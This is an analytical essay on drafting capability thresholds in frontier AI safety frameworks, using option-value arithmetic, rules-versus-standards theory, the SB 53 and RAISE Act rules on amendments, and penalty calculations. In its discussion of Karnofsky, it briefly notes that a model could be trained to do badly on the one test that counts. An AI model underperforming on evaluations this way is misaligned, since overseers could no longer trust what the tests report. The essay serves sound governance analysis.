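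The required accuracy also rises with the stakes. With even odds of danger, an all-clear justifies dropping the safeguards only if q is above 1 minus the cost of safeguards divided by the harm. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the test must be right more than 98 percent of the time. If it is 10,000, the figure is 99.8 percent. This is awkward for anyone who asks for flexibility about catastrophic risks on the grounds that they are so uncertain. (A lower prior chance of danger makes an all-clear easier to trust. If only one model in a hundred were dangerous, a 90 percent test would be good enough even for a harm of 1,000.)

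When q = 0.9 and the harm is 100, a developer should use any safeguard that costs 10 or less, whatever the test result, so it doesn't need a sophisticated threshold for these. The test is worth most when always using safeguards and never using them cost the same. If safeguards cost 50, both fixed rules cost 50 and following the test costs 30, so the option to follow it is worth 20.

#### Compared with what?

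The same test looks far more valuable when compared with a worse fixed rule. Never using safeguards costs 50 and following the test costs 15, so discretion saves 35. Someone arguing for flexibility could truthfully quote that figure, but the developer could save 30 of the 35 without testing, by switching to the other fixed rule.

Economists found something similar when they studied tropical forests in Costa Rica. The OECD chapter reports that option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to people elsewhere in the world. A drafter may likewise learn more from better estimating the harm or the cost of safeguards than from carefully calculating option value.

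Suppose waiting for the test also delays a useful product, at a cost of 8. Following the test then costs 23 in total, so the developer would do better to install safeguards today for 20. The test still has some value for a developer that has decided to wait, because waiting without it would cost 28.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes two measures that differ in this case. The quasi-option value, from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of learning for someone who waits, which is 5 here. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with the best choice available now, which is zero here. Flexibility may therefore have value in the quasi-option sense even when waiting is a mistake.

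### When the developer bears only part of the harm

So far, the decision-maker has counted all the harm. A developer has less reason to, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Suppose the developer pays the full cost of safeguards but bears only a share b of the harm.

After a warning from a test with q = 0.9, the model has a 90 percent chance of being dangerous. Skipping safeguards would cause expected harm of 90, of which the developer bears 90b. The developer will use safeguards, which cost 20, only if 90b is at least 20, so the switching point is b = 2/9, or about 22 percent. At b = 0.2, the developer's own expected loss after a warning is only 18, so it skips safeguards. It also skips them after an all-clear, so the test doesn't affect its decision. Under discretion, society's expected loss is then 50, which is 30 more than under the fixed rule of always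 using safeguards.

The expected social cost jumps from 15 just above 2/9 to 50 just below it. Better testing hardly helps, since the switching point is 0.2 / q and even a perfect test (q = 1) lowers it only to 0.2.

Nobody knows b for a real developer. Lawsuits, lost customers and the personal views of staff all raise it. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so if a catastrophe did ten times that much damage, they would bear at most a tenth of it. Competition makes the problem worse. If safeguards also sent 10 in profit to a rival, they would cost the developer 30 and the switching point would rise to one third. (A penalty for ignoring warnings can lower the switching point, and a review of amendments can stop a developer from redefining the warning. Later sections add both to the example.)

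A mediocre test can leave society worse off than no test, even if the developer obeys every warning. If b = 0.5 and there is no test, the developer's own expected loss from skipping safeguards is 25, so it installs them and society's cost is 20. If it has a test with q = 0.7, an all-clear lowers its expected loss to 15 and it skips them, although the expected harm to society is still 30. Following the test costs society 25 on average, compared with 20 without it.

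Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, find a similar effect in a much more general setting. A firm develops a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and the development cannot be undone. The firm is less cautious than society and learns more than the regulator as it goes. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask which policy gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, however the firm learns and whatever its exact preferences.

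The proposed rule is a hard limit that the regulator moves as its own information changes. Up to the limit, the firm pays no extra tax for developing the technology further and can act on what it knows privately. The firm is less cautious than the regulator, so if it wants to stop before the limit, a regulator with the same information would want to stop too. At the limit, the firm has to stop however confident it feels.

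A hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Each month without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident that the technology is safe, until it continues when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Without the limit, even a small difference in caution between the two can lead to very bad results.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add learning that comes simply with time. The policy with the best guarantee is then a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator again adjusts as it learns. Scaling up slowly keeps open the option of stopping later. When the number of technology levels is finite, they prove that this is the only policy that both offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it partway. This matters in practice because a firm that expects the regulator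 to give in later may act now to influence the new rules.

These results suggest that a developer can safely make a capability threshold stricter on its own evidence, but should loosen it only on evidence that the regulator can see. They don't support fixing the threshold forever, because the limit moves.

In these papers, the regulator can observe how far the technology has gone and enforce a complete stop, but observing dangerous AI capabilities is still an unsolved problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo also say that planning for the worst case is not often a good guide to policy, though they think risky technologies are an exception because a firm's growing optimism is such a natural way for things to go wrong.

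### The case for waiting to regulate

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) uses real options to argue against passing AI bills early. In Rinehart's account, regulators hold an option much like a company's, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they understand the problem. The benefits of a new rule should therefore have to justify both its direct costs and the loss of flexibility.

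Rinehart would rely on existing law in the meantime. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection powers, product recalls and court cases. California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI is one example of such a tool. He also concedes that the regulator's option creates regulatory uncertainty for companies. In the worked example, uncertainty that cost companies more than 5 would cancel the whole gain from waiting for the test.

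But not every postponed decision is a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) lists three requirements from research on business strategy: a credible right to act later, a limit on the losses in the meantime, and a meaningful decision at the end.

A legislature that waits may fail all three. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, as Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality*, so it is doubtful that Congress could act promptly on new evidence. If a dangerous model is already in use, the losses in the meantime have no obvious limit. And "wait and see" involves no real decision unless someone has said what evidence would end the wait. Rinehart argues that detection is more important than prevention for existential risks, but detection helps only if the danger grows slowly enough for people to stop it after detecting it.

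### Irreversibility on both sides

Rinehart treats passing a law as the step that is hard to reverse, while Arrow and Fisher worried about destroying the environment. Both kinds of irreversibility can be present at once, as in the OECD chapter's description of global warming. Society cannot recover the money it has spent on cutting emissions, and it cannot easily reverse the warming either.

A developer can rewrite a capability threshold in an afternoon, but nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Being able to delay a release is therefore worth more than being able to revise the threshold, and a drafter who leaves the threshold open while the release goes ahead keeps only the less valuable option.

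The worked example shows how much this matters. Keep q = 0.9, and suppose the test result arrives only after the release. The developer could wait in either of two ways:

- **Release without safeguards and add them after a warning.** If a share f of the harm happens before the result, the expected cost is 50f for the early harm, 5 × (1 − f) for later harm that the test misses, and 10 for safeguards, or 15 + 45f in all. This beats the fixed rule's 20 only if f is below 1/9.
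- **Release with safeguards and remove them after an all-clear.** If the developer has spent a share g of their cost by the time of the result, the expected cost is 15 + 10g. This beats 20 as long as g is below 1/2.

Both developers are waiting for the same test before they commit. The one that starts with safeguards can tolerate a much longer delay. The choice of default can therefore matter more than whether the threshold is fixed or flexible.

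The value of f depends on how the developer releases the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can add filters or withdraw it, and f may be small if someone is watching closely. If the weights are public, safeguards added later do not reach existing copies, so f is effectively 1. Theft of the weights has the same effect. Winter and Bullock point out that a lab with secure weights can delay deployment when a model turns out to be dangerous, but a foreign power that already has the weights can use them as it likes.

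Caution can also do permanent damage. Winter and Bullock say that regulation arguably held back nuclear power, and that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheap nuclear energy could have saved. If safeguards delayed a medical treatment, patients could not get the lost years back. The estimated loss from using safeguards should include such harms. If including them raised that loss from 20 to 60, the better fixed rule would be never to use safeguards, with a loss of 50, while following a 90 percent test would reduce the loss to 35. Even when a harm is irreversible, choosing the right default requires estimating the losses both with and without safeguards.

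### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulating now while they build the capacity to regulate well later. They call this "radical optionality". They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form the risks and benefits will take, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that building the necessary institutions takes years.

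Their programme includes reporting and transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security for weights, and hiring experts. In the worked example's terms, most of these measures either raise q or enable the government to act on a warning. This is a stronger position than waiting alone, because it helps produce the evidence that would make waiting worthwhile.

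Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money and effort on getting this information. They say the stakes would justify the expense even if there were a 95 percent chance that it did no good. The worked example suggests some caution. A perfect test is worth 10 there, half the cost of safeguards. It would still be worth only 10 if the harm were a million, because the developer could avoid the harm without testing by always using safeguards. High stakes alone justify precaution, but they justify enormous spending on information only if precaution is also very expensive. Winter and Bullock think restricting AI would cost a great deal, so their case depends on that belief as much as on the size of the danger.

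Winter and Bullock also favour flexible rules, and their best example is California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed by Governor Newsom in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading reasoning model. Changing the bill's figure would have required a new bill, whereas an agency could have updated a regulation much faster. But Winter and Bullock acknowledge that legislators probably included the figure to reassure startups that the bill wouldn't apply to them. A figure that an agency could change at any time would have reassured startups less.

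They defend state laws against early federal preemption for the same reason. A broad ban on state AI laws would be hard to repeat or reverse in a slow Congress, so they want Congress to choose a federal approach before it preempts state laws. Rinehart uses the same theory to warn against rushing into state laws. Both sides reach different conclusions largely because they worry about different irreversible steps.

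Critics may object that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their proposals only gather information, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. A harder, unresolved problem is that somebody eventually has to decide when to use the option, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Bullock (2026), a shorter statement of the proposal. A government with excellent tests but no agreed trigger could keep collecting evidence indefinitely.

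Legislators can also keep flexibility by regulating early and revising the rules as evidence comes in. In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) treat regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They combine this with a precautionary starting point because the harm could be close to existential. This approach works only if governments are willing to reopen their decisions, whether to tighten the rules or loosen them.

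Even then, time is useful only if someone uses it productively. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator that promises to cap the monthly chance of a catastrophe and to let development fall no more than 12 months behind schedule. The regulator makes both promises before it knows how productive safety research will be. In Gan's numerical scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. That takes at least 17.2 months, even if the lab uses all its computing power for safety.

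Development would take 18 months at full speed, so with the permitted delay the lab has 30 months. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes. This figure is a lower bound because the lab also needs computing power to develop the model. Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan takes the scenario's numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the research produced no protection, a longer pause would not make the next model safer, and the models already in use would remain dangerous during the pause. A developer that asks for more time before it commits to a threshold should therefore say what work it will do with that time and what result would change its decision.

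## Drafting a threshold as a general standard

A drafter who doesn't know where to put a threshold can write a general standard instead, and leave someone to decide later what it requires for each model. By then there should be more evidence. But that person will often work for the developer, and a product launch may depend on the decision.

### Kaplow on rules and standards

In his influential 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*, the Harvard law professor and economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while courts settle part of a standard's content afterwards. If the speed limit is 55 miles per hour, a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. If the law bans "excessive" speed, the court also has to decide how fast was too fast.

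A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone has to do the research in advance, but it is then easier to apply. Under a standard, people have to guess what a court will say, and the court has to work out the answer each time. Rules are therefore better for situations that recur often, and standards for those that are rare or where people will learn a lot between the writing of the law and the court's decision.

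Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise threshold takes 100 days of staff work to write and 2 days to apply to each model, while a general standard takes no work in advance and 22 days per model. The precise threshold takes less work overall once the developer applies it to more than five models. But if new evidence forces a complete rewrite after every three models, the precise threshold takes about 35 days per model, which is more than the standard. Which option takes less work therefore depends on how many models the developer assesses before it has to rewrite the threshold.

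That number may be small. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research on June 8, 2026 and again on July 24, according to a changelog reproduced in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). But if several developers shared a threshold, they could share the work. With five developers and three models each, the work in the example falls to about 9 days per model. A precise threshold therefore makes more sense for a state or an industry body than for a single company.

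Kaplow also pointed out that rules don't have to be crude. For example, a drafter could improve the doubling clause in the first section without turning it into a standard, by counting extra successes per hundred attempts instead of using a ratio.

Part of Kaplow's account applies poorly to safety frameworks. When courts decide cases under a standard, their decisions become precedents, and people gradually learn what the standard requires. This depends on cases reaching court. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue over a broken framework. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, so a developer may interpret its own standard for years before a judge does.

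### Karnofsky's case for looser commitments

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has made one of the most detailed arguments for looser commitments. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, he led the development of version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary safety framework. In that version, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and Karnofsky defended the new policy when it came out in February 2026.

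Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment can require the wrong action. The less confident a company is that a commitment will still make sense later, the more it should worry about making one. Under the old policy, Anthropic worked hard to stop people from stealing its model weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against other attacks.

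A company can also amend a mistaken commitment, which doesn't require vague wording. And some commitments can be rigid with little danger. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing or investment for safety goals, and board approval before Anthropic releases models above a certain capability. A discovery about virology, for example, is unlikely to make board approval a mistake.

Karnofsky himself believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) without something very much like the old, stricter RSP. He says the work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and that a public goal backed by the company's leaders got them to cooperate.

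Karnofsky also worries that people who find a requirement unreasonable will satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose. Precise thresholds do carry this danger, since a developer can train a model to do badly on the one test that counts. But loose wording doesn't make anyone follow the purpose either. Karnofsky describes confusion inside Anthropic over whether one of its security standards required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time available, and the standard not very ambitious without it. A company can choose the easier reading of such a standard without breaking any promise, and an outsider would struggle to object.

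He accepts that a company with the flexibility to do the right thing can also do nothing. The new RSP requires public risk reports, but he doesn't think its wording ensures that they will be good. He expects companies to compete on the quality of their reports and relies on employees who take the policy seriously.

Karnofsky's most troubling argument is that the old RSP made it harder to judge test results impartially. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which could have badly damaged the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

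The pressure he describes comes from the consequences of crossing the threshold, though, and would exist however the company worded it. A vague threshold makes that pressure easier to give in to. If a framework names the test and the trigger, an employee who wants to report that the model has crossed the threshold can point to the number. But if the framework calls for an overall judgment, the employee has to persuade colleagues who want to release the model.

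The main objection to a general standard in a developer's framework is that the party interpreting it has a commercial interest in the answer. Williams and Freund similarly object that, under the new RSP, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it will "effectively be grading its own homework". The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Karnofsky replies that outside review is still experimental and that few organisations could do it impartially. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

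Karnofsky's argument is strong against a precise threshold that would stop a company from working while its competitors continue, but much weaker against one that requires a safeguard the company can realistically adopt. If the consequence is so harsh that nobody would admit a model has crossed the threshold, the drafter should first make the consequence more realistic and keep the threshold clear.

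### OpenAI's "holistic judgment"

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows what a general standard looks like in a document that the law requires a developer to follow. It has three capability tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It also covers harmful manipulation, but sets no tiers for it.

OpenAI begins by running automated tests before it releases a model. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, but doesn't give the figures in its framework. OpenAI notes that low scores on some tests can help rule out a tier, but high scores don't prove that the model has reached it. It therefore considers other evidence, such as expert attempts to get dangerous help from the model. The final determination "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence",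 including how sound the test methods were.

One reason to draft a threshold as a general standard is that a single measurement can be unreliable. METR, for example, could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol and relied on other evidence. A framework that based the decision on the time horizon alone could easily have produced the wrong answer.

But OpenAI doesn't state how much weight each kind of evidence gets, or what happens when they conflict. It could discount either a high or a low score because the test was flawed, so someone with every test result still couldn't work out whether the model had reached the tier.

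OpenAI's cyber tiers contain no numbers, though the company calls them measurable thresholds. A model can reach the second tier by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, while one route to the third requires novel attacks on "hardened" ones. The second biological tier requires a model to give novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021.

Proving that a model had reached the top tier wouldn't be enough to prove a breach. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but it doesn't assign particular safeguards to particular tiers. The state would therefore also have to show that the risk was unacceptable after OpenAI had added its safeguards.

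OpenAI's default is cautious in practice but weak as a commitment. As an example of using safety margins, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This describes only its past decisions. If OpenAI changed "we have treated" to "we will treat", outsiders could hold it to this default.

The framework still contains some things to enforce. The right-hand column below assumes that an investigator can see OpenAI's internal records.

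| What OpenAI commits to | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|
| Run automated tests before deployment | Whether OpenAI ran them, and which performance levels it had set beforehand |
| Judge all the evidence on whether a model has reached a tier | Whether OpenAI considered the evidence, but rarely whether it reached the right answer |
| Not deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable | Whether OpenAI had itself found the risk unacceptable |
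| Document why the risk is acceptable, and when that reasoning might stop holding | Whether the document exists and names such conditions |
| Publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Whether OpenAI met the deadline |

The fourth commitment lets a developer give a vague standard some definite content, one decision at a time. If OpenAI recorded in March that a risk was acceptable because the model could not complete a certain laboratory task, and an outside tester showed in May that it could, OpenAI would have to reconsider that judgment or explain why its own reason no longer mattered.

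### Why OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two documents

OpenAI designates this framework as the one SB 53 requires and also uses it as the public summary of its framework for the EU's Code of Practice. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may go beyond the law, may define catastrophic risk differently, and does not depend on legal limits on computing power.

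Anthropic similarly explains that its Frontier Compliance Framework addresses SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. The RSP remains voluntary and describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

These reasons are sensible, since a company may hesitate to try a new safety practice if every failed experiment could be a violation. But when the documents are separate, the duty to comply with the published framework may not cover a precise promise that a developer makes only in its voluntary policy. A state lawyer could argue that the two documents together form the framework, since OpenAI writes that together they describe its practices. The lawyer could also argue that the ban on misleading statements applies. Both arguments are harder to win than a case about a promise in the designated document.

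OpenAI's legal document covers more risks than its Preparedness Framework but is less precise on at least one of them. Both define the highest cyber level in nearly the same words. For self-improvement, the Preparedness Framework has a numerical test, the fivefold speed-up described earlier. In the legal document, OpenAI treats self-improvement as a possible cause of loss of control, and the top tier there describes a model "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects", with no figure. OpenAI addresses manipulation only in the legal document, where it calls its approach exploratory.

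The Anthropic documents show the same difference in coverage. The Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks as well as radiological and nuclear threats. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the RSP has no radiological or nuclear category and no longer mentions cyber operations. The RSP has a numerical threshold for automated research. In version 3.0, a model reached that threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

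The compliance framework's thresholds have followed the voluntary policy closely. According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic revised the framework's risk tiers on March 2, 2026, six days after it released version 3.0 of the RSP. In June it clarified how the threshold for automated research works in practice, and on July 24 it revised that threshold again to match version 3.4. The two documents should therefore be about equally precise on automated research.

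A changelog entry like "revised our threshold" doesn't show whether the new wording is stricter, looser or clearer. A drafter who wants to copy Anthropic's approach should compare the tiers in section 2.4 of the compliance framework with the RSP line by line. Comparing the compliance framework with its own earlier versions is harder, because Anthropic had withdrawn all three from the site that hosts them by the time Zhu collected the documents. Anthropic had published marked-up copies of most RSP revisions, so outsiders could trace changes more easily in the RSP, which is voluntary, than in the compliance framework, which Anthropic must obey.

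A company can also move promises from its voluntary document into its legal one. Zhu found that Anthropic removed its commitments on security audits from the RSP in version 3.0 and that they reappeared in a compliance document. Anthropic didn't connect the two changes in its announcement, but the move may have made those commitments easier to enforce.

Readers can't tell from this wording why a company chose it. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the legal document and may have preferred phrases that are hard to breach. But the document also has to satisfy two legal systems, and there may be no sound test to write down. Either could also explain the wording.

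Other companies have also removed numbers from their thresholds. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as "substantially accelerating" AI research compared with the rates of 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as an example. It later replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had sharpened its definitions. In December 2025, xAI required a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. Six months later, it replaced the figure with general criteria for acceptable risk. (The old limit was precise, but not demanding. A model could pass while being dishonest almost half the time.)

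The first section argued that a duty to follow their own frameworks pushes developers to write them vaguely. Zhu's data don't show such an effect so far. In the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. In the five completed afterwards, 72 percent did. Eight revisions are far too few to rule the effect out, and a commitment can become weaker without becoming vaguer. AI models also helped code the changes, and no second human coder checked Zhu's judgments. Zhu does not infer intent from the figures.

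### How large a penalty would have to be

The worked example from the previous section shows how vague wording can weaken enforcement. In that example, a developer that bore only 20 percent of the harm ignored a warning because safeguards cost 20 and its own expected loss without them was only 18. If ignoring the warning also brought an expected penalty above 2, the developer would use the safeguards.

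The expected penalty is the actual penalty multiplied by the chance that the state can prove a breach. Suppose that chance is 0.8 under a precise threshold and 0.2 under a vague one. The penalty must then exceed 2.5 under the precise text and 10 under the vague text. More generally, if the developer bears a share b of the harm and the state proves a breach with probability p:

> Penalty needed = (20 − 90b) / p

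The probabilities are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any values. If the chance of proving a breach falls to a quarter, the penalty has to be four times as large.

To compare these figures with SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation, suppose the harm is $1 billion, the law's cutoff for property damage. One unit is then $10 million, and safeguards cost $200 million. Under the precise text, the penalty needs to exceed $25 million, so the state would have to prove more than 25 violations at the maximum rate. Under the vague text, it needs to exceed $100 million, which would require more than 100 violations.

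How a court counts violations therefore matters a great deal, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as one. The table below uses the earlier case of ninety days without a promised safeguard. It shows the share of the harm the developer would have to bear before it obeyed the warning, if a court counted one violation or ninety. Without any penalty, that share is 22.2 percent.

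| | One violation ($1 million) | Ninety violations ($90 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Precise threshold (p = 0.8) | 22.1% | 14.2% |
| General standard (p = 0.2) | 22.2% | 20.2% |

A single maximum penalty makes almost no difference. Ninety such penalties would change the behaviour of the developer in the example, which bears 20 percent, if the threshold were precise, but would fall just short under the vague text. When less money is at stake, the maximum penalty for one violation can be enough. This is the case if safeguards cost less than $8 million under the precise text, or less than $2 million under the vague text.

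Vague text also makes it more likely that a developer that used the safeguards will be found in breach. If that chance were 5 percent, complying would reduce the developer's risk of being found in breach by only 15 percentage points, from 20 to 5, and the penalty would need to exceed 13.3 instead of 10. Some developers may respond to this uncertainty with extra care, but a small maximum penalty gives them little reason to.

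On the other hand, a precise threshold may miss some of the warnings that matter, as Karnofsky fears. Suppose it applies to only half of them, and the penalty is between 2.5 and 10. The developer then uses safeguards after half of the warnings, and the expected cost to society is 32.5. Under the vague text, the developer ignores all of the warnings, and the expected cost is 50. In this example, an incomplete threshold that the state can enforce is better than a perfectly flexible but unenforceable one. Always using safeguards would be better than either, with an expected cost of 20.

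A developer risks more than the penalty. A court can order it to make changes under other laws, as California has asked in its suit against OpenAI, and customers may leave. These consequences could cost the developer much more than $1 million, but they too depend partly on whether anyone can show that it broke its commitments.

### Making a general standard easier to enforce

Sometimes a general standard is the best a drafter can do. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI doubts that testing before release is the best approach at all, and an invented number would not help. The drafter can still make the standard easier to enforce by stating the default, naming who decides, and requiring reasons before the release. For biological weapons, such a clause might read:

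> We will treat a model as able to help untrained people build a biological weapon unless we have good evidence that it cannot. Our head of safety, who has no responsibility for sales or launch dates, will decide this before each release and record the reasons. We will publish those reasons on the day of release, along with the findings that would make us reverse the decision.

"Good evidence" is still open to interpretation, and the head of safety still works for the company. But if the developer releases the model without the record, the state can prove a breach without calling a virologist to testify. If there is a record, later findings can contradict it. The clause also removes the developer's easiest defence, that nobody had shown the model to be dangerous.

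If these changes raised the chance of proving a breach from 0.2 to 0.5, the penalty needed in the example would fall from 10 to 4. In the $1 billion case, it would fall from $100 million to $40 million. The combined penalty for ninety violations would then be more than enough, but the penalty for a single violation would still be far too small.

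## Drafting a precise threshold that can be amended

A precise threshold is easier to enforce than a general standard, but it may be set at the wrong level. The developer can correct it later if the framework includes an amendment procedure. That procedure needs as much care as the threshold, because a threshold hardly binds a developer that can change it overnight.

### Whether a change can take effect before publication

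*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the central section of California's SB 53, requires a large frontier developer that makes a material modification to its framework to publish the new text and a justification "within 30 days". The developer doesn't have to announce the change beforehand, get approval or wait before relying on it. It could loosen its biological threshold on March 1, release a model under the new text on March 2, and publish that text on March 31.

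A state lawyer could dispute this, and the stronger argument would be about when the developer changed the framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a framework as "documented" protocols, so a decision that nobody wrote down probably doesn't change it. The lawyer could also argue that the old framework binds the developer until it publishes the new one. The developer must write, implement, comply with and publish "a frontier AI framework", and a court might read all four verbs as referring to the same text. But this reading is hard to defend, because the 30-day rule assumes that the developer has already made the modification when it publishes.

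Other duties narrow the gap when a developer releases a model publicly. By the day of release, the developer must publish summaries that include the steps it took to fulfil its framework. If the summaries let readers assume that the old threshold still applied, the developer risks breaking the ban on misleading statements about compliance. A developer that only uses a model internally doesn't have to publish these summaries, so the gap can last the full 30 days.

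SB 53 doesn't set a standard for the justification or define "material". But it does require each framework to describe how the developer will update it, including any criteria that trigger updates. A developer could use that description to promise 60 days' notice, and the duty to adhere to the framework should cover that promise too.

The final text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), has the same 30-day rule. It sets the maximum penalty, on which published summaries differ, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Hochul signed this version on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services will write the rules and may consider further reporting requirements, including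 that developers send it their frameworks. It could perhaps use that power to see amendments in advance, but the text gives much less support for a power to veto them.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to keep a changelog recording how and why they updated their frameworks, with a version number and date. They must also give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming an update. That is faster than California's 30 days, but the AI Office may still see the change only after it has taken effect.

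The Code also requires a developer to have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market. The text doesn't state whether this deadline applies to updates. If it does, a developer can't loosen a threshold in the last fortnight before a launch and use it for that launch. If it doesn't, the developer can do so the day before. (The Code is stricter about changes to models. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a new risk report must finish the report before it makes the changed model available.)

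### OpenAI's procedure and METR's example

The "Update and approval process" section of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't name anyone who has to approve a change. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may propose one. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. OpenAI then presents material updates "for oversight" to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland. It doesn't promise to do so before they take effect, or to drop an update that either body opposes.

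METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for developers, is stricter on this point. A board-level risk committee and internal audit must both approve updates. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board and is independent of the company's executives. The draft's publication deadline is the same 30 days. METR doesn't present the document as its ideal framework.

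| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code | OpenAI | METR's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve a change? | Nobody specified | The developer describes its own process | Nobody named | Board-level committee and internal audit |
| What must the developer explain? | A justification | How and why it changed the text | Changes and justifications | Why and how it changed the text |
| When do outsiders learn of it? | Public: within 30 days | AI Office: within 5 business days | Public: within 30 days | Public: within 30 days; AI Office: within 5 business days |
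| How often must the developer review the framework? | Yearly | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt it | Every 12 months | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt it |

None of these procedures sets separate rules for tightening and loosening a threshold or gives thresholds an expiry date. Only the Code's two-week deadline deals with a change made while the developer is assessing a model.

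### Why changing a threshold should cost something

Economists have studied a similar problem in personal saving. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) considers people who want to keep their choices open because they expect to learn more about their needs, but also want to restrict those choices because they expect to be tempted to overspend. The paper finds that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. An earlier version (2003) notes that the analysis also matters where one person's choice affects others.

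A developer approaching a launch is in much the same position. It will know more about its model than when it wrote the framework, but it will also want to sell the model. A minimum level of savings corresponds to a set of safeguards that no amendment can remove. Halac and Yared analyze governments in a similar way, since governments tend to overspend but also know things about the economy that rule-makers don't. A fiscal constitution can't list every possible shock, so some discretion may be best.

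A floor of this kind allows no exceptions. But Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected part of the 2006 paper. They showed that the best contract can include "money-burning", which requires a person to give something up, with no benefit to anyone, to choose a certain option. This requirement may deter someone who is merely tempted without stopping someone with a real need.

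Susanne Lohmann's 1992 article *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* made a related case for escape clauses. In Lohmann's model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but it can still overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. Without the penalty, the appointment would not restrain the government. The power to overrule matters during a severe shock, when the banker might otherwise stick to a harmful policy. If the penalty is moderate, the banker sets policy independently in normal times and gives way to the government in extreme ones.

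### Adding amendments to the worked example

The earlier worked example shows how large that cost should be. In that example, a model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, safeguards cost 20 and prevent a harm of 100, and a test is right 90 percent of the time. Suppose the framework requires safeguards, but the developer may amend it to drop them at a cost of k, which could be staff time, an outside review or a delay.

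Consider a developer that acts in society's interest. It keeps the safeguards after a warning and amends the framework after an all-clear. Apart from the amendment, this costs 15, as before. The developer also pays k half the time:

> Expected cost = 15 + 0.5k

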